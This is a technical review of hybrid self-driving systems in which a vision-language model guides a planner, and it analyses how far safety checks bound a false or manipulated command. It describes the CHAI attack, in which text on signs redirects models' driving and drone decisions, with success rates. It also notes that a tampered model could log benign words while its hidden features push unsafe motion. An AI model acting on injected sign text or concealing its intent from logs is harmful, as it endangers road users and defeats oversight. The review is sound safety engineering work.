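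Ignoring a vehicle is more dangerous than giving it a low weight. If the model's output makes the controller ignore the van, the safety term disappears and the optimal gap is zero. A hard minimum distance wouldn't help if the same output also removed the van from the list of obstacles that the constraint covers. Sha and colleagues let the model exclude vehicles so that the controller could focus on relevant traffic. In their example, the model ignores a car waiting to turn left and attends to a slow one ahead, which is sensible as long as the first car doesn't start its turn.

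The paper's own tests suggest that the language model prevented collisions by setting the controller's weights and suggested controls, not by choosing which vehicles to ignore. At intersections without traffic lights, the controller had two collisions in 25 scenes with fixed settings, and still had two when the model could only predict paths and choose which vehicles to ignore. It had none when the model could set only the weights and suggested controls. Giving the model both powers made the driving more efficient and reduced the number of runs that failed to reach the destination from two to one. A developer could have kept most of the safety benefit without letting the model choose which vehicles the controller ignored.

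The prepared pool of weights does limit LanguageMPC. If every setting in the pool gave safety a large weight, a manipulated model couldn't choose the 1-meter gap. But the pool would then work much like a longer list of commands, and the protection would come from the engineers' choice of settings. Sha and colleagues argue that the controller stays robust because the language model influences only costs and never commands an action directly. This helps when the model is slow, but less when it is wrong, because the safe distance is one of the costs it influences.

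### What the constraints guarantee

If the optimizer finds a solution, the planned trajectory satisfies every written constraint, whatever command the VLM sent. But this guarantee depends on conditions that have little to do with the optimizer.

The planner needs correct perception, so its obstacle list has to come from a source the attacker hasn't fooled. If a manipulated VLM supplied the list, it could send "keep lane" and leave out the van. Chen and colleagues write their obstacle constraint as a hard limit but don't specify which part of the system supplies the obstacle list. They tested the planner with a map shifted by up to 2 meters and wider margins around the obstacles. The tests show some tolerance for position errors, but they don't cover missing objects.

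The problem also has to be feasible, meaning that at least one trajectory satisfies all the constraints. A car traveling at 10 meters per second needs 6.25 meters to stop if it brakes at 8 meters per second squared. If a pedestrian steps out 5 meters ahead and there is no room to swerve, no trajectory keeps the required distance. The optimizer then returns no solution, and the car does whatever its engineers chose for that case, such as braking as hard as it can.

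A plan can satisfy every constraint and still leave the car unable to stop in time. The controller in Chen and colleagues' system plans 3 seconds ahead, which is ample at 4.2 meters per second. At 30 meters per second, a car covers 90 meters in that time, but on a wet road where it can brake at only 4 meters per second squared, it needs 112.5 meters to stop. A stationary truck 100 meters ahead would be beyond the end of the plan but already too close for the car to stop. A false "speed up" command can therefore make the car too fast to stop in time without breaking a constraint at any step. Engineers can prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the car can still stop safely.

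Treating a command as a constraint rather than a cost can also make the planning problem infeasible. If "change lane left" were a constraint while another car occupied the left lane, no trajectory could satisfy both it and the minimum distance. Chen and colleagues chose soft costs partly to avoid this infeasibility. A manipulated model that could add constraints could also trigger the fallback at any time.

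Traffic rules protect the car from a false command only if engineers write them into the planner. DriveMLM has them in the VLM's prompt, which includes the rules that vehicles must stop at a red light, must not cross double solid lines to overtake and must not hit anything. In one of Wang and colleagues' own tests, the car went through a red light when a user instructed it to. The model also made the decision in another test, where it refused to overtake because all the lanes were full.

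Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, wrote similar rules as ordinary code. One requires "stop" whenever the VLM reports a red light for the car's lane, and another forbids a lane change toward a blocked lane. They used the rules to train and score the model, but not to block commands in a moving car. The model's output satisfied the rules in 97.2% of complex scenes, although it chose the correct maneuver in only 80.1% of all test scenes. The figures can differ this much because the code checks the command against the model's own description of the road, so "keep speed" passes if the model misses a red light.

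For these reasons, Greer and colleagues conclude that safety in this kind of system depends mainly on the downstream planner. They say the step from an abstract decision to precise limits on motion is often underspecified. "Yield" could mean slowing slightly or stopping completely, and a planner can't enforce the difference unless someone specifies it.

### What a false command can still do

Even a planner with good perception and strict rules will carry out some false commands. "Stop" is the easiest to exploit because the planner can almost always execute it without breaking a distance constraint. A false "stop" can leave the car blocking an intersection or a fire station driveway. Engineers could require a second reason for every stop, but then the VLM couldn't stop the car for a danger that only it had recognized.

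A mistaken lane change can be equally smooth. The planner waits for a gap, signals and moves over, and the car ends up in a lane that leads onto the wrong highway or is reserved for buses. The planner could reject the bus lane if its map marks the restriction. It could reject the lane to the wrong highway by checking it against the route, unless it treats the model's command as a reason to leave the route. DriveMLM's "borrow" decisions add a risk on a two-lane road, where the borrowed lane carries oncoming traffic and safety depends on how far ahead the car's sensors can detect an approaching vehicle.

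The planner gives the least protection against the VLM's mistakes when only the VLM can read a sign. Suppose a sign reads "road closed" because the pavement ahead is fresh concrete. The planner's map shows an open road, and its laser scanner measures a flat, empty surface. If the VLM sends "keep lane", the car drives into the concrete without violating any of the planner's constraints.

These errors also occur without an attacker. Yang and colleagues had a VLM choose steering and speed behaviors together, and it was right in 80.1% of 574 ordinary test scenes, compared with 58.4% for a simple rule-based method. Its accuracy fell to 56.9% on about 100 scenes where the answer depended on traffic signs, the lowest of the six difficult categories they tested, and was 66.8% in construction zones. Signs and construction zones are among the main reasons for adding a VLM, but its commands are less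 reliable there, and the planner has the least information to correct them.

### The CHAI experiments

Burbano and colleagues' CHAI attack, which uses text on signs to change a model's decisions, shows that such false commands are not hard to induce. Besides DriveLM, they tested it on a drone that chooses a roof for an emergency landing, on CloudTrack, a drone system that looks for a vehicle matching a description, and on a small robotic car. Each ran on either GPT-4o or InternVL. The attacker could place text in view of the camera and query the model beforehand, but had no access to the model's internals or the vehicle's software.

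The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer, with and without a sign, on images that the researchers hadn't used to develop the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
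| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In the robotic-car trial, a second small car blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers put printed signs on or next to the second car and varied the lighting and positions. In one response, GPT-4o identified a risk of collision if the car moved forward, but still told it to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

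The robotic-car percentages count the model's responses to photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. DriveLM also used recorded street images, so no car moved in that test. Only the drone landing trial measured the resulting motion, and it did so in a simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs when a sign was present.

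Burbano and colleagues describe no independent planner or obstacle check between the model's decision and the vehicle's motion in any of these tests. In the robotic-car trial, a planner with its own laser scanner would probably have kept the car stopped, because the second car was in its path. An obstacle constraint wouldn't have helped CloudTrack, because following the wrong vehicle is just as safe as following the right one.

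## Sending commands or features to a learned planner

In CHAI's robotic-car trial, a learned planner might have kept the car stopped, because the human drivers it learned from stop behind stationary cars. But unlike a classical planner, it would have had no written rule requiring it to do so.

Developers accept this because learned planners handle ordinary traffic well. *Senna* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that these planners perform well after training on large datasets but lack the common sense for rare, complex scenes, and it uses a VLM to supply that common sense.

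### How a network takes in a message

A planner network computes with numbers, so the VLM's decision must first be converted to numbers. Senna encodes the command before passing it to the planner. A common encoding is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents one command and that training adjusts to help the planner.

Gariboldi, Tokida and colleagues (2025), in *VLAD*, write down where the command enters. Their VLM picks a direction, such as "turn left", and a learned planner called VAD computes the trajectory

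$$\tau = P(q_{\text{agents}}, q_{\text{map}}, s_{\text{car}}, c)$$

Here $q_{\text{agents}}$ and $q_{\text{map}}$ are VAD's internal summaries of nearby road users and the road layout, $s_{\text{car}}$ is the car's own state and $c$ is the command. $P$ is a neural network, so training determines how strongly $c$ affects its output relative to the other inputs. The command specifies only direction, but $P$ outputs the car's position at each future moment, so changing $c$ can also change the speed. VLAD also writes an explanation of each decision, but $P$ doesn't receive it, so a passenger could read a sensible explanation that doesn't reflect how the network computed the trajectory.

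*DiffVLA* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) represents the VLM's decision as a one-hot code, a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other. The system combines this code with the navigation instruction and passes it to a diffusion planner, which starts from noisy trajectories and removes the noise in steps. The starting trajectories come from groups of similar human drives. The code acts as a prior, making some trajectories likelier without ruling any out. Starting from human driving should discourage bizarre maneuvers, but even an ordinary lane change is dangerous when another car is in the way. The planner also receives a list of detected objects, which makes collision checks possible, but these would limit the VLM's authority only if a failed check always ruled out the trajectory.

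A VLM can also send the planner geometry. In Wang, Tan and colleagues' *Bird's-Eye-View Informed Reasoning Driver* (2026), or BIRDriver, the VLM sends at most three key points, each with a position and a heading, and the planner draws a full trajectory through them. The VLM receives only a top-down drawing that shows other vehicles as boxes, with no camera images. It therefore can't read the text on a painted sign, although a false box in the drawing could still reach it.

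Some designs consult the VLM only when they need it. In Qian, Luo and colleagues' *FASIONAD++* (2025), the fast planner scores its own trajectory, estimates the uncertainty of that score, and calls the VLM if the score is low or the uncertainty is high. The VLM then returns a behavior command and answers to yes-or-no questions about the scene. A manipulated VLM has no influence through these messages while the score is high and the uncertainty is low. But an attacker who can make the scene look strange might trigger the call, and the planner's own estimates would then be least reliable.

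Other stacks send the planner the VLM's internal features, an approach Hu and colleagues call implicit guidance. AsyncDriver, for example, guides its planner with numbers from the last layer of a language model. *SOLVE* connects the VLM and the planner more closely by having them share one visual encoder. An image pattern that causes an error in a shared encoder could cause errors in both at once.

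### Why a short list no longer bounds the motion

A learned planner has no equivalent of $X(s)$, the set of trajectories that satisfy a classical planner's written constraints. Four speed commands and five direction commands make only 20 messages, but that doesn't limit how dangerous the resulting trajectories are. It doesn't strictly limit their number either, because a diffusion planner starts from random noise and can produce different trajectories for the same command.

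Nothing in the original Senna forced the planner to follow a good command from the VLM or reject a bad one. *Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two simulated drives in which Senna crashed. In one, the VLM correctly chose to slow down, but the planner responded too late and hit the car ahead. In the other, a vehicle cut in, the VLM wrongly chose to accelerate, and the planner did not brake in time to avoid hitting the merging vehicle.

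Much of this comes from the training data. Developers often derive the command from the human trajectory that the planner has to reproduce, so the two always match. *DriveMA* (2026), for instance, trains its model to generate a trajectory from the expert's behavior command. Human drivers rarely change lanes into another car, so such data contains almost no cases of "change lane left" with the left lane occupied. If the planner receives that combination on the road, it must extrapolate.

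BIRDriver prepared its planner for ordinary VLM errors by adding random noise to the key points during training. The noise had a spread equal to the VLM's average error, which was 1.08 meters sideways, so the planner learned to tolerate a point that is about a meter off. A false point in the neighboring lane would be about 3.5 meters off, more than three times the spread. Noise that large occurs about once in 800 draws, so the planner had little chance to learn how to handle such an error.

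A further test suggests that this planner can't ignore an unhelpful message. On a benchmark of rare situations, the planner scored 48.9 out of 100 without a VLM and up to 55.3 with key points, but only 34.7 when the VLM sent just the end point of the trajectory. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing intermediate points, which left the planner unable to find a way to its target. If the planner could ignore a poor message, its score would have stayed close to 48.9.

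### How Senna-2 makes the planner follow

Song and colleagues treat disagreement between the VLM and the planner as the main defect of earlier systems, and designed Senna-2 to remove it. Its three-billion-parameter VLM receives one front-camera image, the navigation command and the car's speed, and makes one decision about speed and one about direction. An adapter combines the embeddings of both decisions with the VLM's final hidden states, the internal numbers from which it produces words. The adapter's output adjusts values throughout the diffusion planner, so it can affect every part of the trajectory.

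In the first of three training stages, the VLM and the planner learn separately from about 10,000 hours of human driving. A program labels each recorded trajectory with a decision, such as "decelerate", and the VLM learns to predict the label. The developers then freeze the VLM and train the adapter and planner to reproduce the human trajectories.

The second stage works on agreement. The same program converts the planner's trajectory $\tau$ into a decision and compares it with the VLM's decision $d$. If they match, $C(\tau, d) = 1$, otherwise it is 0. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

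$$L = (1 - C(\tau, d))\,(L_{\text{planner}} + \gamma L_{\text{VLM}})$$

where $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two parts. When the VLM and planner disagree, both learn from what the human driver did. When they agree, the loss is zero and neither changes. Suppose the VLM chooses "accelerate" toward a stopped van and the planner speeds up. The loss is zero even if the human driver braked.

In the third training stage, Senna-2 drives through 3D reconstructions of 1,044 risky real-world scenes. If a collision is less than three seconds away, training pulls each point of the trajectory back toward the one before it, which slows the car. If the car is needlessly slow, training stretches the trajectory. The VLM then learns to predict the decision that matches the improved trajectory.

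Song and colleagues measure agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 when the VLM's decisions and the planner's trajectories match perfectly. The score rose from 0.637 for Senna to 0.760 for Senna-2, a gain of 19.3%. On 256 reconstructed scenes held back from training, the share in which the car was at fault for a collision fell from 11.1% to 7.7%, about nine fewer scenes. Collisions of any kind still happened in 26.9% of scenes. The table shows what each stage contributed.

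| System | Agreement (F1) | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without a VLM | n/a | 28.8% |
| Senna-2 after stage 1 | 0.701 | 14.4% |
| Senna-2 after stage 2 | 0.764 | 11.8% |
| Senna-2 after stage 3 | 0.760 | 7.7% |
| Original Senna | 0.637 | 11.1% |

Adding the VLM halved at-fault collisions, which is a strong argument for having one. The evidence for making the planner agree with it is weaker. After stage 2, Senna-2's planner agreed with its VLM far more often than Senna's did, but had about as many at-fault collisions. Stage 3 then cut those collisions by a third, although agreement fell slightly, so practice at avoiding collisions seems to have mattered more than agreement.

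Song and colleagues disagree. They point out that RAD, a planner also trained by trial and error but without a VLM, still had an at-fault rate of 11.3%, and they credit their alignment method for the difference. Both factors may have contributed, but the published comparison doesn't include stage 3 without stage 2, which would help separate their effects.

### Why obedience adds authority

A high agreement score doesn't show whether the planner follows the VLM or the VLM follows the planner, and stage 3 deliberately moves the VLM toward the planner. Forcing the command is a better test of whether the planner obeys. Senna-2 includes such a test on an empty simulated road, where the decision was held at "accelerate", "keep speed" or "decelerate" for a whole drive, and the car's speed followed. In recorded scenes, Senna-2's planned speeds also formed distinct groups under different speed commands,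 while Senna's overlapped heavily.

The planner's motion changes more when the message changes. This helps when the VLM correctly sends "decelerate" for a hazard the planner has missed, because the planner then avoids the crash that Senna had. But it also gives a false "accelerate" more effect.

A simplified planner shows why the benefit and the danger grow together. Suppose it has to predict how far to the left a human driver would steer. Its own sensors suggest a distance $y_s$, with typical error $\sigma_s$, and the VLM's message suggests $y_m$, with typical error $\sigma_m$. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate way to combine the two is

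$$\hat{y} = (1 - w)\,y_s + w\,y_m, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

Suppose the planner's own error is 2 meters. If the VLM's error is also 2 meters, $w$ is 0.5, and a false message that points one lane over, 3.5 meters to the left, moves the car 1.75 meters. Retraining with a VLM whose error is only 1 meter raises $w$ to 0.8, and the same false message moves the car 2.8 meters. The car moves farther because the planner has correctly learned that the VLM is usually worth following.

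The earlier point that a more accurate model has no more authority behind the same interface assumes that the planner stays the same. Retraining a learned planner with a better VLM changes $F$, the function that turns messages into motion, and probably increases the VLM's authority.

Unlike this formula, a real network can vary $w$ from scene to scene. When its sensors clearly detect a car in the left lane, its own error is small and it could learn to give "change lane left" little weight. It may learn this if the VLM makes mistakes during training, as happens when developers freeze an imperfect VLM and train the planner on its outputs. If all the training commands are correct, it can't learn this, because $\sigma_m$ is zero and $w$ is 1 everywhere. Senna-2's third stage penalizes dangerous trajectories whatever the command, which could help the planner learn to discount bad commands. But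 it also corrects the VLM, so conflicts between a bad command and a safe trajectory become rarer as training goes on.

Even a well-trained planner would rely on the VLM most where its own sensors provide the least useful information, such as at the "road closed" sign in front of fresh concrete. It would therefore be least likely to reject a false message from the VLM in those situations.

### Testing whether a planner can disregard a bad command

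*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests obedience and safety together, because counting refusals alone proves little when a planner that never changes lanes will never obey a dangerous lane-change command. It mostly tests single models that take an instruction and output motion, but a planner that receives a VLM's command faces the same problem.

SimLingo accepts instructions in plain language. Xie and colleagues ran it on 150 simulated routes with instructions that were unsafe at the moment they arrived, and recorded 66 collisions. When they added a tag directing the model to prioritize instructions, collisions rose to 166. The tag raised compliance with safe instructions, measured on roads without traffic, only from 52.4% to 55.6%. In 300 real scenes, they also replaced the navigation command with a turn that would cause a crash or take the car off the road. AutoVLA's driving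 score fell from 88.2 to 70.7, while CuriousVLA's fell by only 6.2 points, so the tendency to follow bad commands varies a lot between models.

Their own model is explicitly trained to recognize when to disobey. Before it outputs a motion, it classifies the instruction as one to carry out at once, follow cautiously or override. This step cut traffic violations under unsafe instructions from 47 to 10 and collisions from 46 to 40, but the model also hesitated over safe instructions and followed only 59.8% of them. The researchers then added a network that predicts what would happen if the car obeyed, and compliance rose to 83.0%, with 38 collisions. A planner can evidently learn to be more selective about commands, though 38 collisions on 150 routes is still a lot.

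A car that turns left on command might have turned left anyway, so one successful run doesn't show that the planner followed the instruction. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the same scene twice with opposite instructions, both safe, and checks whether the car carries out both. Across six driving models, in 93.2% of successful runs the model failed the opposite instruction in the same scene. A seventh setup, built around Senna's VLM, completed 12.2% of individual instructions but none of the 192 pairs. *ICR-Drive* (2026) similarly varies the instructions along whole routes, and some of its variants contradict the intended route.

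To test a hybrid stack, engineers could freeze the planner, disconnect the VLM and feed in every command on the list, using pairs of scenes that differ in one respect. For a command to move left, the left lane could be empty in one scene and occupied by a car in the other. A planner that has learned to disregard bad commands changes lanes only when the lane is empty. If it stays in its lane in both scenes, it is ignoring the command, and it may also ignore a genuine "stop". If it changes lanes in both, the VLM can cause a collision.

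For Senna-2, the engineers would have to replace the hidden states as well as the decision, because the old hidden states could still encode the original choice. They could record the replacement states in another scene where the VLM chose "change lane left".

This test works only if the planner has evidence against the command, which it lacks when only the VLM can read the sign.

### Why features are harder to bound and audit

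Engineers can try all 20 commands in a given scene, but a feature message might contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Even 100 numbers, each rounded to ten levels, would allow $10^{100}$ different messages. Camera images can produce only some of them, so an attacker with a painted sign has fewer options than one who has tampered with the model, but still too many to list.

Features are also harder to interpret than commands. An investigator who finds "change lane left" in a log can check whether the left lane was open, and an engineer can write a rule that blocks the command on a certain road. Neither can be done directly with features, which are lists of internal numbers. Wang and colleagues cite the difficulty of tracing the intention behind features as a drawback. Training sets the meaning of each number according to what helps the planner, so retraining can change it. Engineers could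 limit how large the numbers get, but a small change in the numbers could still cause a large change in the car's path.

Logging the VLM's words next to its features helps only if the two match. In Senna-2, the planner receives both, so a tampered VLM could in principle output "keep speed" while its hidden states push the planner to accelerate. The hidden states can carry a decision, since after stage 1 a version with hidden states and no decision embeddings scored 0.688 for agreement, compared with 0.660 for a version with only the embeddings.

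Adding hidden states to the decision embeddings brought the end of the planned trajectory about 7 centimeters closer to the human driver's, but reduced at-fault collisions only from 14.8% to 14.4%, a difference of about one scene in 256. Song and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison after the later stages, where the benefit might be larger. On these figures, a developer could remove the hidden states, which are the hardest channel to audit, and lose very little safety.

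### Waymo's arrangement

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses features in a system of this general type. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes two parts that work side by side. A sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, laser and radar data for fast reactions. A driving VLM, trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on Waymo's own driving data, interprets rare and complex scenes from camera images. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory.

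Waymo's driving VLM sends information to the decoder at least partly as embeddings. Waymo says its model uses learned embeddings as a rich interface between components. *ML at Waymo* (2026), a talk by Tsui, the company's head of machine-learning platform, includes a diagram in which "VLM embeddings" pass from the driving VLM to the decoder. The diagram also lists text prompts among the inputs, and semantics, rationales and text tokens among the outputs. The full models are too large for a car, so Waymo trains smaller versions to imitate them and gives the onboard system the same overall structure.

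Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls the VLM's contribution high-level semantic "hints". Fast processing and sensor fusion handle the immediate driving because the VLM is slow and has weak spatial awareness. This division is sensible, and the fast encoder gives the decoder independent evidence about obstacles. But "hint" describes how Waymo intends the message to work. The VLM's authority depends on how the decoder would respond to any embedding it might receive, including one that no genuine scene would produce.

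The two posts and the slides don't give enough information to estimate that. They don't specify how large the embeddings are, how often the VLM updates them or how long the decoder keeps using an old one. They also don't report how the car drives when the VLM's message is missing, or whether training included misleading messages that the decoder had to disregard. Waymo has a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory, but it hasn't published how often a false VLM message changes the trajectory that reaches this layer, or how many of those changed trajectories would pass the check.

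## Proposing a trajectory that another system checks

A VLM can also plan a full trajectory and leave another component to decide what to do with it. A trajectory can convey details that "change lane left" can't, such as how widely to swing around the stopped van, but it consists entirely of positions and speeds, which VLMs judge poorly. If the trajectory went straight to a controller, the model could command any motion the car is physically capable of. The model's authority therefore depends on how the next component treats a bad proposal.

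### From proposal to motion

Suppose the VLM proposes to pass a van at 8 meters per second, moving two meters to the left and then back. The proposal is a list of points a tenth of a second apart, each with a position, a heading and a speed.

A downstream check can start with physics. From the points, it calculates the forward acceleration $a_k$ and the curvature $\kappa_k$, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. At every point $k$ it requires

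$$|a_k| \le a_{\max}, \qquad v_k^2\,|\kappa_k| \le a_{\text{lat}}$$

The sideways acceleration is $v_k^2\,|\kappa_k|$. On a curve with a radius of 30 meters, it is 2.1 meters per second squared at 8 meters per second, which is normal for a city turn. At 15 meters per second it is 7.5, which is close to the limit of ordinary tires on dry pavement and beyond it in rain. The check also has to compare the start of the trajectory with the car's current position. If the VLM took half a second to answer, a car traveling at 8 meters per second has moved four meters since the camera took the picture.

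The collision test needs a list of objects from sensors and software that the VLM doesn't control. For each moment in the plan, the test places the car's outline at its proposed position and every other object's outline at its predicted position, then checks for overlaps. The predictions are the weak part of the test. If a cyclist's predicted path is straight, the test will accept a trajectory that leaves the cyclist no room to swerve around a pothole. Distance rules partly account for this uncertainty by requiring a gap even where the test finds no collision.

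The last check in this example is for traffic law. It uses speed limits and lane markings from the map and the color of the traffic light from a camera. It would also need an exception for the van, because a strict rule against crossing a solid line could leave the car stuck behind it.

If the proposal passes every test, the controller follows it. If it fails only because the car would pass the van too fast, the check could repair it by keeping the path and lowering the speeds. A more general repair finds the acceptable trajectory closest to the proposal $\tau_m$:

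$$\tau' = \arg\min_{\tau \in V(s)} \lVert \tau - \tau_m \rVert^2$$

Here $V(s)$ is the set of trajectories that pass the check in situation $s$. Replacing a rejected trajectory with the closest one in $V(s)$ keeps the car moving, but the replacement usually lies at the edge of what the rules allow. A manipulated model could keep proposing to drive too close to cyclists, and the car would pass each of them with the smallest permitted gap.

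A check without repairs rejects the proposal and performs the fallback $b(s)$:

$$F(s, m) = \begin{cases} \tau_m & \text{if } \tau_m \in V(s) \\ b(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model may propose any trajectory at all, its authority is

$$A(s) = V(s) \cup \{b(s)\}$$

A VLM that proposes trajectories can choose any motion the rules permit, while one that sends a classical planner one of 20 commands can choose among at most 20 of those motions. The VLM therefore has more authority when the rules are used to check its proposals than when the same rules constrain a planner that follows its commands.

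### A rule for following distance

"Keep a safe distance" is too vague for software to enforce. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for rules of this kind. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

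where $v_r$ is the speed of the car behind and $v_f$ the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_f$. The rear car keeps accelerating at $a$ for a response time $\rho$ before it brakes, and then brakes at only $b_r$, a rate that it can be relied on to achieve.

Take two cars traveling at 20 meters per second, or 72 km/h. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, can accelerate at 3 meters per second squared and brakes at 4, while the front car can brake at 8. During the response time, the rear car covers $10 + 0.375$ meters and reaches 21.5 meters per second. It then needs $21.5^2 / 8 \approx 57.8$ meters to stop, while the front car stops in $20^2 / 16 = 25$. The minimum gap is

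$$10 + 0.375 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43 \text{ meters}$$

or slightly more than two seconds of driving.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the front car could also brake at only 4 meters per second squared, 18 meters would be enough. If rain cut the rear car's braking to 3, it would need 62 meters. Cautious values make the check reject many ordinary trajectories, because other drivers regularly pull into a 43-meter gap, while looser values let more dangerous proposals through. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard to which NVIDIA lists itself as a contributor, covers the assumptions such safety models make.

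When the gap becomes too small, RSS also requires the rear car to brake at $b_r$ or harder, after its response time, until the gap is safe again. A car that follows this rule won't hit the car in front as long as the assumptions hold, but another car could still hit it.

### The Simplex pattern

A check is of little use if it rejects a plan too late for the car to stop. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute dealt with this problem in the 1990s, when they developed the Simplex architecture to run new control software without having to trust it. The new software normally runs the machine, but a switch can hand control to a trusted backup that is simple enough for engineers to verify.

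Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup can keep the car safe. The switch accepts an action $u$ from the untrusted controller only if

$$f(x, u) \in R$$

where $x$ is the car's current state and $f(x, u)$ is its state one control cycle later. If the exact result is uncertain, every state that could result has to lie in $R$.

Suppose a car is traveling at 10 meters per second toward the stopped van, now 14 meters ahead. The backup brakes at 4 meters per second squared and needs 12.5 meters. If the VLM proposes to hold the speed for another tenth of a second, the car will cover 1 meter and still need 12.5 to stop. The total is 13.5, so the switch accepts. If the VLM proposes to accelerate at 3 meters per second squared, the car would cover slightly more than a meter and then need 13.3 to stop. The total of 14.3 is too much, so the backup brakes immediately and stops the car 1.5 meters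 short of the van. (The example ignores any delay in the brakes.)

Then a car that starts in $R$ stays in $R$, whatever the VLM proposes. The proof doesn't depend on how the VLM works, so engineers can retrain or replace the model without repeating that part of the safety argument. That is a strong reason to use the pattern with a neural network that nobody can fully verify.

The proof depends on the van's measured position, the grip of the road and a safe backup. Braking to a stop works on a quiet street but may not on a highway. Engineers also have to decide when the VLM gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the vehicle has slowed down, a manipulated model could make the vehicle accelerate and brake repeatedly, so the switch might require several seconds of acceptable proposals first.

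Many systems described as a VLM working with a conventional planner have no such switch. Some use the VLM's proposal to generate a new trajectory, and others rank it against alternatives.

### Refining the proposal

*DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLM that produces a trajectory in stages. The VLM describes the weather, road and lanes, identifies the most important objects, and chooses a sequence of behaviors from 17 categories. It then describes each decision by its action, object and duration, and finally writes the trajectory as coordinates, token by token.

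Their hybrid version, DriveVLM-Dual, compensates for the VLM's poor sense of distance in two ways. It matches the objects that the VLM has named with those from a 3D detector, then adds the detector's positions, headings and past tracks to the VLM's prompt. If the detector missed an object, the VLM has to rely on the image alone. A faster planner also refines the VLM's trajectory. Tian and colleagues write this step for a neural planner as

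$$W_{\text{fast}} = \text{Planner}([W_{\text{slow}}, f])$$

where $W_{\text{slow}}$ is the VLM's trajectory and $f$ stands for the planner's other inputs.

A classical planner uses the VLM's trajectory as the starting point for an optimizer. A typical optimizer makes small changes until none of them improves the trajectory. It cannot move a path from the left of a traffic island to the right, because the paths in between hit the island, so the VLM's trajectory can determine which side the vehicle takes. An optimizer that always found the best trajectory overall would give the same answer from any starting point, and the VLM would have almost no authority. With either optimizer, hard constraints would keep the result inside the permitted set.

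Neural planners offer no such guarantee. Tian and colleagues tested three on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. The table shows each planner's average distance from the human driver's path over three seconds and its average collision rate.

| Planner | Distance alone | Distance with VLM | Collisions alone | Collisions with VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.03 m | 0.39 m | 0.31% | 0.20% |
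| Small network similar to AD-MLP | 0.44 m | 0.31 m | 0.20% | 0.13% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.31 m | 0.14% | 0.10% |

Each combination did at least slightly better than the VLM alone, which scored 0.40 meters and 0.27%. These results come from recordings, in which the other cars don't react to the planned trajectory.

UniAD's error went from 1.03 meters to almost exactly the VLM's own, which suggests that the planner followed the proposal closely. However, both trajectories may also have been close to the human driver's path. Testing the planner with deliberately bad proposals would distinguish between these explanations. If the refined trajectory moved toward a bad proposal as readily as toward a good one, the refiner would be giving the VLM authority rather than limiting it.

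The team, several of whom worked at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, also ran DriveVLM-Dual on a production vehicle. A fast end-to-end planner ran on one processor and the VLM on another. The VLM, kept below four billion parameters to fit, took 410 milliseconds on average, in which time a car at 20 meters per second covers about 8 meters. The two systems ran independently, and the fast planner could plan with or without the VLM's trajectory. Because that planner was learned, the hard constraints of the optimizer version offer no guarantee for this car, and any firm limit would have to come from another check further downstream.

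### Ranking the proposal against others

Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, trained two versions of the same driving planner, one with features from a VLM and the other with features from a vision-only network. The VLM version did better in 176 of the 279 test scenes where the two versions differed strongly. These included 139 of the 187 complex scenes, and 12 of the 15 with work zones or cones. The vision-only version did better in 55 of the 92 scenes of simple lane keeping. A system that could choose the better trajectory each time would get the benefits of both.

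HybridDriveVLA, the first of their two systems, attempts this with a learned scorer. It starts with the two trajectories and creates nine blends of them:

$$\tau_\alpha = \alpha\,\tau_{\text{vision}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\tau_{\text{VLM}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 0.9$$

The scorer processes the scene with its own small image network and predicts how each of the 11 trajectories would rate for safety, progress and comfort. The car takes the one with the highest total. Some blends can be worse than both originals. If one original passes a traffic island on the left and the other on the right, a blend halfway between them may hit it. A wrong VLM trajectory would also alter every candidate except the vision-only one.

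Ang and colleagues scored each method on NAVSIM, a benchmark that combines collisions, road boundaries, progress and comfort into a score out of 100.

| How the system chooses a trajectory | Score |
|---|---|
| Always the vision-only trajectory | 88.88 |
| Always the VLM trajectory | 90.80 |
| Best method based on the networks' internal features | 90.96 |
| DualDriveVLA | 91.00 |
| Learned scorer, two trajectories | 91.75 |
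| HybridDriveVLA (learned scorer, 11 trajectories) | 92.10 |
| Perfect choice between the two trajectories | 93.58 |

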